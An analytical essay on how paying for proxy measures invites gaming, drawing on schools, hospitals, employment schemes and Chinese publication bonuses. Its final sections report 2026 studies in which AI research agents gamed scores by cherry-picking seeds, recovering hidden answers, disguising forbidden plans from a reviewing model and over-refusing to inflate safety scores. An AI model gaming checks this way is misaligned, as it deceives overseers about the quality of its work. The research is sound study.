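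The test's error has to be small enough for the number of attempts the foundation expects, with no extreme values. A fault rate of 1 percent is harmless with ten entries but ruinous with a thousand. Repeating the test on the leading entries would remove most random faults, but not those from a material that gives a false reading every time. The foundation should set the threshold within the range where it has already seen the proxy and the goal improve together, and 80 percent is above anything it has tried. Tampering with the test should also be harder for a team than doing the work.

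A proxy can fall short of all this and still be worth paying for. One that is 30 degrees off from the goal captures three-quarters of the possible surplus, provided the bonus is no larger than the proxy justifies and nobody would have done the work unpaid. The foundation could also include durability and impurities in the measure by paying for a year of output from a working factory, but it would then have to wait a year and spend millions of dollars to test each entry.

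## What paid measures did to schools, hospitals and universities

Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled the neglect of unmeasured work in 1991, but people who studied organisations had been describing it for decades. In 1956 V. F. Ridgway published a short review of how performance measures had affected factories and offices. One public employment agency had rated its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and spent too little time finding people jobs. Ridgway doubted that adding more measures would help, because staff would have to guess which mattered most.

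The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known title in 1975, in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. Kerr also noted that American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once their side had won, while those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour of duty, however the war was going. This example supports paying by result, since the army in Vietnam was rewarding time served. Kerr advised looking at what an organisation rewards before blaming the people in it.

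Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, dates from the same years. It holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's wording covers only the statistic, not the activity. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. In some American cities, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and a sociologist who studied the practice believed that some burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. The clearance rate was then false, and the courts were giving lighter sentences to the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

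Campbell also described an early outcome-based contract. Schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired companies to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each child's gain on a test. The companies taught the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the companies replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. They were right about the contract, which had made the score the goal when it was only a proxy for learning. Campbell still thought that such tests could be good indicators of what children knew, as long as teachers were teaching normally.

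### Rats and cobras

In 1902 the French authorities in colonial Hanoi, afraid that rats would bring plague from China, offered the public about a penny for each rat killed. City hall did not want to handle thousands of dead rats, so it asked for only the tails. The goal was a city with fewer rats, and the proxy was the number of tails. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They then found villagers farming rats, and a black market that brought in more from across northern Vietnam.

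The story is better documented than most of its kind. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), the historian describes finding a file of more than 100 sheets in the French colonial archives. It listed the number of rats killed each day, from about 500 on the first day to more than 20,000 on one later day, with almost no explanation. Vann reconstructed the rest from memoirs, medical records and other archives. Made in China Journal's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* describes this work as more than two decades of research. The daily totals do not show how many tails came from farms, so nobody knows how much of the money went to fraud.

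A more famous story says that people in Delhi bred cobras to collect a British bounty. It has no comparable documentation, so the rats are a better example.

### Answer sheets in Chicago

The best measurement of outright cheating comes from Chicago's public schools. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could then close the school and dismiss the staff. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade. The city wanted children to learn more, and it measured learning by their scores on a multiple-choice test that many teachers gave to their own classes.

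Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two signs of cheating in every test answer pupils gave between 1993 and 2000. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and stalled the next, as they would if the children had not really learned anything. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as fifteen pupils in a weak class all giving the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest. Either sign can have an innocent cause, but in ordinary classes the two are almost unrelated. They appeared together often enough to imply that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year.

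In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt check the method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the normal test, and staff had no chance to interfere. The classes they suspected most had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, twice the city's average of 14.3. On the retest their gain fell to 12.6. Classes with large gains and no suspicious answers had gained 20.6 points and kept all of it on the retest.

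Cheating rose after the 1996 reforms, but only in low-scoring classes, where the reforms' threats were real. In a class one standard deviation below the average, the probation policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. That is a large response to a mild incentive. Nobody's pay depended directly on the scores, and the city had not yet closed and restaffed any elementary school on probation.

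Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat than those who did not. The retest worked well as a measure once somebody else was in charge of it, so the fault was mostly in the verification. Jacob and Levitt think ordinary safeguards, like those for university entrance tests, would prevent much of this cheating at low cost. Other researchers have documented that teachers also neglect subjects the test leaves out, which better safeguards would not prevent.

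### Waiting times and heart surgery

In the early 2000s the English health service gave each hospital and ambulance trust zero to three stars, based mainly on a few targets such as waiting times. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood (2006) call "targets and terror", the chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose their job.

Reported waiting times fell sharply. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of patients on the lists had waited that long. All four countries had similar tax-funded health services, so the comparison suggests that the targets had a real effect.

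Gaming was also common. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to get under the limit. Emergency departments had four hours to deal with each patient. Some made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the target, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

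Emergency department figures give a rough idea of how much of the improvement was real. Officially, the share of patients who spent less than four hours there rose from 77 percent in 2002 to 96 percent in 2004–05. In surveys from about the same period, the share who reported spending less than four hours there rose from 69 to 77 percent. Patients may misremember how long they were there, but they seem to have noticed less than half of the official improvement.

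Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall gain was genuine, because the government relied on data from the trusts it was judging and rarely audited them. They suspect that it did not want to check. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, has no doubt that the targets worked, because managers concentrated on waiting times and these fell. Both views are reasonable. A patient who got a hip replacement a year earlier benefited even if another hospital was falsifying its waiting list, but an assessment of the targets should also count the patients who lost their vision.

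Surgical death rates are much harder to falsify than waiting times, but surgeons can choose their patients. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The goal was better care for people with heart disease, and the proxy was the death rate among those who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country. They followed all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons could not choose who was in that group.

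The number of bypass operations went up, but all the extra operations were on healthier patients. Sicker patients did worse than before. They had more repeat heart attacks, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent. There was some benefit, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Overall, Dranove and colleagues judge that the policy did harm during the years they studied.

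The policy would have seemed a success to anyone who looked only at bypass patients, as earlier researchers had, because deaths in that group fell. Anyone who pays by success rate can make the same mistake if the people doing the work decide which cases to count.

### Finding jobs for people who would have found them anyway

British employment schemes had the same problem, and money was directly involved. From 2011 the government's Work Programme paid companies to find jobs for the long-term unemployed. A company received a small fee for each person it enrolled, which the government later dropped, but most of the money depended on the person getting a job and keeping it for months. The programme was meant to help everyone, and the hardest cases most.

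In *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, Carter and Whitworth (2015) explain the two standard ways companies game such a scheme. Creaming means concentrating on the people who are easiest to place, and parking means neglecting those who are hardest to place. In an invented example, a company receives £4,000 for each person who finds work. Without help, Ann has a 30 percent chance of finding work and Bill has a 5 percent chance. Spending £300 on training each of them would raise Ann's chance to 40 percent and Bill's to 10 percent. Training Ann brings in an extra £400 on average and training Bill only £200, so the company makes the most money by training Ann and leaving Bill alone.

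The government tried to prevent this by sorting people into nine groups and paying more for the harder ones. But it sorted them mainly by the type of benefit they received, which is a poor guide to how employable somebody is, so companies were paid the same for easy and hard clients on the same benefit. Companies then sorted clients themselves. A worker at one company described a traffic-light system in which "green" clients had a meeting once or twice a week and "red" ones might get a phone call once a month. The worker said that nobody used the word "parking", but that it was happening. The government's own evaluation also concluded that it was happening.

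The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) reports that companies bid for the contracts planning to spend £1,360 on each new claimant of sickness benefit, then cut this to £630, less than the £870 they planned to spend on an ordinary jobseeker. Only 11 percent of these claimants got a lasting job, half the government's minimum of 22 percent, although earlier schemes had done about as badly. The cut may reflect parking, the neglect of clients who are hard to place in work, but the companies said they had moved to cheaper services such as group work, which suited some clients better.

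Paying by result partly protected the taxpayer. The programme produced 29 percent fewer successful outcomes than planned, but the government paid only 19 percent less than planned because it owed the joining fees regardless of results. Each outcome therefore cost 14 percent more than planned.

A bigger worry is that the government paid for jobs that people would have found without the programme. If a company trains 100 people like Ann and 40 of them find work, the government pays £160,000. If 30 of those 40 would have found work anyway, each additional job costs £16,000, four times the price in the contract. In *Work programme*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked the government to use control groups to measure the additional effect. A research funder has the same problem if it pays for a discovery that somebody was about to publish.

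### Cash for papers

Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began to pay its scientists $25 for each paper in a journal covered by the international index now called Web of Science. Nanjing then published more of these papers than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row, and other universities began offering similar payments. The goal was good science that the rest of the world would notice, and the proxy was a paper in an indexed journal.

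Quan, Chen and Shu (2017) collected 168 of these payment policies from 100 universities for *Publish or impoverish*. Rewards ranged from $30 to $165,000 a paper. In 2016 a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author an average of $43,783, about five times the average annual salary that Quan and colleagues report for a professor. A paper in the large open-access journal *PLOS One* earned $984. Less prestigious universities paid more than elite ones for the same paper, despite much smaller budgets.

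Under one such policy, a professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal over about five years, roughly one a week. Each paper reported the structures of new crystals from the laboratory, and together they earned more than half of all the cash that the university paid out. Nothing in the account suggests that the results were false, but the policy gave the professor no reason to try anything harder.

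China's output of indexed papers grew about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013. Quan and colleagues call the cash policy successful because of this growth, but admit that they did not test whether the policy caused it. Spending on research and development grew 33-fold in the same period, which could by itself explain the increase in papers. The evidence of harm does not establish cause either. Corrections to papers by Chinese authors rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, much faster than the number of papers, but a correction may mean that an author was careless, dishonest or unusually conscientious.

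*PreprintMatch* (2022) compared early drafts with their published versions and found that researchers in China added more authors before publication than researchers in similarly productive countries. It suggests that this happened because universities paid for published papers but not for drafts. That is possible, but 118 of the 168 policies that Quan and colleagues collected paid only the first author, so someone added further down the author list was probably hoping for a promotion or a favour.

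The universities knew they were paying for too many minor papers and changed the measure several times. Early policies often paid the same for any indexed paper. Later ones paid according to the journal's rank within its field or its impact factor, the average number of citations its recent papers receive. By 2015 Zhejiang University paid $45,000 for a paper in *Nature*, up from $6,000 in 2002, and had cut its payment for a paper in *PLOS One* from $900 to nothing. These changes moved the incentive away from quantity, but a journal's average citation count is a poor guide to any single paper in it.

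In February 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying cash bonuses for papers and to stop hiring or promoting people solely on the number of papers or citations, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020) describes the two documents the government issued as guidelines and more detailed trial rules. Researchers welcomed the change, though some feared it would make Chinese science less competitive. The education ministry said it was not rejecting indexed papers as such, according to China Daily's *China moves to change paper-reliant academic evaluation system in universities*.

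Two years later, *PreprintMatch* found no effect of the ban in its data. It may have been too early to see one, since papers can take years to appear. The ban also removed only the most visible reward. If hiring committees still count papers informally, scientists have nearly as much reason to produce them as before.

### Citations and significant results

Fifteen of the Chinese policies paid for citations. Scientists can raise their counts by citing themselves and each other, although citations seem closer to the goal because other scientists have to find the paper useful. In Italy, the best-studied case, national rules made promotion depend partly on citation counts from 2011. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (*PLOS One*, 2019) measured the share of each country's citations that came from within that country. After the new rules, Italy's share rose in a way that no other large research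 country's did, and it became the highest in Europe. They think the likeliest explanation is that Italian scientists were citing themselves more and trading citations with colleagues. More collaboration within Italy could also have raised the share, but it would be an odd coincidence for that to start in the same years.

Selective reporting is older and probably does more damage, although nobody pays for it directly. Journals prefer statistically significant results, which chance alone would seldom produce, and scientists' careers depend on publishing in journals. Under the usual standard, a test has a 5 percent chance of giving a significant result when there is no real effect. A scientist who runs 20 unrelated tests of this kind has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰), and can then report only that one.

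Unpublished research is hard to track, but Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits managed it in 2014 by studying all 221 survey experiments that a single American programme had approved and carried out. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Most of the unpublished studies that found nothing were never submitted to a journal, because the scientists guessed that journals wouldn't want them.

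Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens reported in 2021 that 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of papers accepted this way. Part of the gap may exist because scientists choose the new format for ideas they already doubt. Even so, if 96 percent of hypotheses in a field turn out to be correct, researchers are either choosing very safe ones or not reporting everything.

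### Papers written with AI

The number of papers was a tolerable measure of a scientist's work partly because a paper took months to write. AI has shortened that time, so the count has become less informative even where nobody is trying to game it. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, but their finding covers many kinds of AI, most of them older than chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues studied language models specifically in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They used software to detect AI-assisted writing in a large collection of preprints, the drafts that scientists post before publication. After authors started using a language model, their output rose by about a third in physics and computer science and by more than half in biology and the social sciences.

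The gains were largest for scientists who are not native speakers of English, which is good news because they had presumably been losing time to the language rather than the science. But Kusumegi and colleagues also found that sophisticated writing in AI-assisted papers was associated with a lower chance of publication, whereas it used to be associated with a higher one. Editors and committees can no longer use good prose as a quick sign of careful work.

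A more worrying example comes from a large American health survey whose data anyone can download. In *PLOS Biology* in 2025, Suchak and colleagues examined papers that used the survey to link one health condition to one possible cause. About four such papers a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The survey has hundreds of variables, so many thousands of pairs are left to publish. When they corrected 28 of the reported links with depression for the number of tests, only 13 were still significant. They suspect that authors or companies selling papers were using AI to produce them in bulk. The timing fits, but they could not show how any particular paper was written.

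Paper counts also leave out work that AI makes more valuable. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) point out that hiring and tenure committees give little credit for building datasets, although a good dataset can be useful for decades and most AI models are soon out of date. If another paper now takes a week and a good dataset still takes three years, a scientist whose committee counts papers has even less reason to build the dataset.

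### Windscreens and Indian schools

Paying for a measure can also work well. In the mid-1990s Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched its installers from an hourly wage to a payment for each windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum. The economist Edward Lazear studied about 3,000 of them in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) and found that output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from the company keeping and attracting faster workers. Pay rose by about 10 percent, so the company and its workers both gained.

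The risk was that installers would rush and the windscreens would leak. But a bad installation usually becomes obvious soon, and the company knew who had done it. That installer had to replace the windscreen without pay. This rule kept the proxy close to the goal of a properly fitted windscreen.

*Teacher Performance Pay*, published by Muralidharan and Sundararaman in 2011, reports a trial in rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 randomly chosen schools could earn a bonus based on how much their pupils' average maths and language scores improved. Another 100 schools had no bonus. The average bonus was only about 3 percent of a teacher's annual pay.

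After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. The maths gain would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Pupils also did better in science and social studies, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, although the bonus didn't depend on those subjects. The multitask model predicts that teachers will neglect whatever the bonus leaves out, but here the opposite happened. Children who read better can probably learn more in every subject. Teachers in the bonus schools were absent as often as other teachers, but said they gave more homework, extra classes and practice tests.

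An earlier trial in Kenya, which Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer reported in 2010, was much less encouraging. Teachers could win prizes for their pupils' results in official exams. Scores rose on those exams but not on other tests, and the gains faded after the prizes ended. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but set no more homework.

### What the successful cases had in common

The difference is better explained by what people had to do to raise the measure than by the size of the reward. The largest Kenyan prizes were worth about 43 percent of a month's salary, or less than 4 percent of a year's, which is close to the average Indian bonus. In Chicago, teachers cheated without any bonus.

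| Case | Who recorded the result | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Safelite | The company, which also heard from customers | Work faster |
| Indian schools | Independent testers | Teach more |
| Kenyan schools | Official examiners | Coach pupils for the exam |
| Chicago schools | Often the pupils' own teacher | Change the answers |
| English ambulances | The ambulance trusts | Change the times |
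| Heart surgery | State authorities, from hospital data | Operate on healthier people |
| Work Programme | The government, from tax and benefit records | Help people who need little help |
| Papers in China | Journals and an index | Publish many routine papers |

Independent checking was necessary but not enough. Officials checked the Work Programme's claims against tax and benefit records, and in 2013–14 they rejected 7 percent of the job claims they examined in detail. This stopped companies from inventing jobs but did not help Bill. In the heart surgery and employment cases, the people doing the work could choose whom to help, and they chose those who would make their results look good. By contrast, a Safelite installer fitted the windscreens the company assigned. The Indian bonus depended on the average gain in a class, so a teacher earned as much for raising a weak pupil's score by ten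 points as for raising a strong pupil's score by the same amount.

The test in India was also harder to coach for. Muralidharan and Sundararaman included both questions that pupils could answer by rote and unfamiliar ones that needed some understanding, and the bonus schools did better on both. The test's design may be why India's results were better than Kenya's, but the two trials differed in many other ways and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

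The effect of an incentive also depended on what people would have done without it. About a quarter of teachers in Indian government schools were absent on a typical day, so a bonus that got those who did turn up to teach more had little good work to displace. The English eye hospital was already giving its patients follow-up appointments, and the target took doctors' time away from those appointments.

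Academic publishing is more like the schemes that failed than those that worked. Scientists decide which results to report, and routine papers are the easiest to produce, especially with AI. A faulty windscreen leaks within weeks and the installer has to fix it, but a faulty paper may take years to come to light, and its author rarely has to return the bonus. Many of the 15 Chinese policies that paid for citations counted them over three or five years, which allowed for some of this delay but also gave researchers time in which they could arrange citations to their papers.

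## What happened when AI researchers were given a score to raise

In 2026 several groups of researchers gave AI agents research problems that a program could score. The agents received a score but no money, and the companies that made them earned nothing extra when the score rose. The experiments therefore show what an agent does when told to raise a number, as a company would probably tell it to do if a funder paid the company by that number. They do not show which companies would compete for such payments, how much they would spend, or whether they would train later models differently. They may also make paying by score look safer than it is, because the researchers wanted to find cheating and published what they found, while a contractor paid by the score would have less reason to look for it.

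### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of how to train a strong AI model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the experiment, a small model took the place of the people. It labelled training examples, often wrongly, and a model about eight times its size learned from the labels.

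The agents had to raise a number called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (fully supervised student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the fully supervised student. Suppose the task is to pick the chatbot reply people prefer. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the fully supervised student is right 80 percent of the time, a student that is right 70 percent of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

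Two members of the team first spent seven days tuning four published methods by hand and reached a score of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Together they worked for 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent proposed its own ideas, wrote the code, trained models and posted its findings on a shared forum. The team gave the agents no fixed procedure because earlier trials with one had gone worse.

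The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who were adapting existing methods and had less working time. People also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, instead of more than four times. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on one test. It probably overstates how good the winning method is, for the same reason that the best of a thousand catalyst tests does.

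### Mathematics, code and a production model

The team tested whether two of the best methods worked elsewhere by applying them to mathematics and computer code, where the student had to judge whether an answer or a program was correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

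The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The model's score on a withheld test rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This was a disappointing result from the part of the experiment closest to practical use.

The production trial is weak evidence of failure, though. The team tried only one method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, and suspects that a better way might have worked. The two accounts seem to disagree about which method it was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe one that scored 0.78 in the main experiment, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried in production.

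### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised the score in ways that the team had not predicted and that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. On the coding data, agents grouped programs by which AI model had written them, because some groups contained more mistakes than others. Agents also repeated the same training with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run, and kept the luckiest result. They recovered some of the hidden answers through the scoring service.

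Another agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge and used the results to decide whether they worked. Outside the experiment, this would be a sensible way to check them. It counts as gaming only because the coding data stood in for problems where no such test exists, and the PGR did not reflect that purpose.

The team had worked hard to prevent shortcuts, but when it fixed one loophole, the agents found others. It had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not reveal whether a program was correct. It used the chat data for the main search because that data had proved hardest to hack. According to Anthropic, the team also detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

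Limiting the number of submissions hardly helped. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the hacks only when it allowed about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. A cap of ten would also deprive an honest agent of most of its feedback.

An ordinary held-out test also failed to expose methods that exploited patterns in the data. The team had set aside some mathematics and coding problems from different sources or levels of difficulty, but these methods did well on those too, presumably because both sets contained the same patterns. The team recommends testing each method on entirely new datasets, as it did when it moved the methods from chat to mathematics and code.

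### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had many more checks. Agents trained small open models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, one at a time. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

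The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each failure. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the shares multiplied together. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40 percent, although the ordinary average is 57. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the method scores zero. An agent therefore gains little by neglecting one test, whereas the catalyst laboratory that neglected durability could still collect its bonus.

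| Failure | What the model does | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
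| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model, and a separate program scored it. Before any training, another AI model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agents also had to write down each method and the reasoning behind it in advance, so they could not invent an explanation afterwards.

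The improvements carried over fairly well to new tests and larger models. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. Methods also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations for another and a judge rates the worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The Petri results are much stronger evidence than the agents' own scores, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

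In an experiment closer to commercial use, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But in this experiment the agent was working to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

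### Where the score and the goal came apart

The August study also has some of the best evidence of what happens without its safeguards. In one variation, a team of agents had to raise the score on a single prompt injection benchmark. Its winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model 12 percent worse on the other. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. All three raised their own score, but their winning methods had an average effect close to zero on the other jailbreak tests. These results fit Budde's argument that a funder can recover more of the value by paying for several independent measures.

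A model can also score well on safety by refusing everything. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 percent of the gap, while methods that passed a check for excessive refusal closed 29 percent. The same thing happened when agents spent a week improving a larger model on ten kinds of safety at once. The highest-scoring entry got 48 on the combined scale, but the winner got 22, because every entry that scored higher had become too ready to refuse. The researchers had expected this and were checking for it, but a funder who wasn't checking would have paid for the entry that scored 48.

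The researchers were less well protected against other side effects. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but with only a few hundred questions on each, the check could miss a drop of around 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these falls could be chance, but ten out of ten would be an odd coincidence, even allowing for the use of the same questions each time. Anthropic nevertheless reports that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says only that capability was "largely" preserved, which is more accurate.

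A higher leaderboard score also did not always bring much better behaviour. For two failures, deception and prompt injection, the researchers ran Petri on a poor method, a middling one and the winner. Petri rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10, so lower is better. On deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A prize for the best score would have rewarded the climb from the middle to the top, though it made little difference to Petri's ratings. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question, since they audited only four methods for each failure.

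### Twenty-eight human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to describe a method, which the team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This result is weaker evidence of who is the better researcher than it seems. The humans could not run an experiment, see the result and try again, which is how the agents made their progress. Each human idea was tried once, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages six people's ideas.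 The best human idea came much closer, since Anthropic says Claude's best method performed 20 percent better than it did. Leading researchers at AI companies, with more time and money, might also have done better than this group.

The humans earned $150 an hour, so one idea could cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the cost of the chips on which they trained the models. A funder could therefore have about 150 methods tried for roughly the price of one human idea. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that started without one, in 30 runs of each. People still chose the failures and the benchmarks, and who should write the measures is a separate question.

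### How often research agents cheat

After the August runs, a monitoring system searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 entries reached the top three for its failure, and none became a winning method.

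The 2.4 percent covers only what the monitor caught. The monitor was itself a Claude model and relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to hide. The rate may also be low because the researchers had removed many of the opportunities.

For *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in each of three data problems and told seven agents to raise a public test score. In one problem, the practice data and the public test contained records from the same sources, such as particular users or devices. An agent could learn the real pattern, or it could look up each source's earlier values, which is useless for a new source. Agents submitted a solution that relied on a shortcut in 57.1 percent of about 1,260 runs, and the gains did not carry over to hidden data. The rate ranged from 21 percent for Kimi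 K2.5 to 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Hacking was only about 6 percentage points less common in the half of the runs whose instructions warned against taking shortcuts to raise the score. In the other half, agents were told only to raise the public score, so an agent that took the shortcut was arguably doing as it was asked. Most of the difference came from one agent, GPT-5.4, whose rate was 62 percent without the warning and 38 percent with it. Ignorance explains little of the hacking, because six of the seven agents showed in most of their hacked runs that they had recognised the problem. Similarly, in *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents trained other models to do well on benchmarks, all the agents showed that they knew the rule against training on test data, yet one of them repeatedly hacked one of the benchmarks.

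The answers to the most uncertain of the three BaitBench problems were random, so an honest agent would have reported that there was nothing to find. Only 16 percent of runs on that problem ended in a hacked solution, compared with 83 percent on the problem with repeated sources. So the agents did not cheat whenever they could, and their behavior depended heavily on the task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models and found unprompted hacking in 30.5 percent of open-ended research runs and 2.9 percent of narrow ones.

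These percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary research, because Prasad and colleagues put bait in every problem and Chen and colleagues counted attempts as well as successes. Funders can still conclude that the rate is sometimes far too high to ignore, and that it depends at least as much on the task and the safeguards as on the model.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a research agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program, with versions kept or discarded according to a score. On a separate set of tasks, which involved making code run faster on AI chips, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 39 percent for a later version and 32 percent for one later still. This is encouraging, because selecting versions by score might be expected to produce better cheats. But 32 percent is still high, and the researchers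 could not tell which changes were responsible for the drop.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the main goal of agents in a security evaluation had seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

### A noisy judge and a useless metric

Averages don't show how a run goes wrong. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact, an AI alignment organisation, followed three runs in detail. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours.

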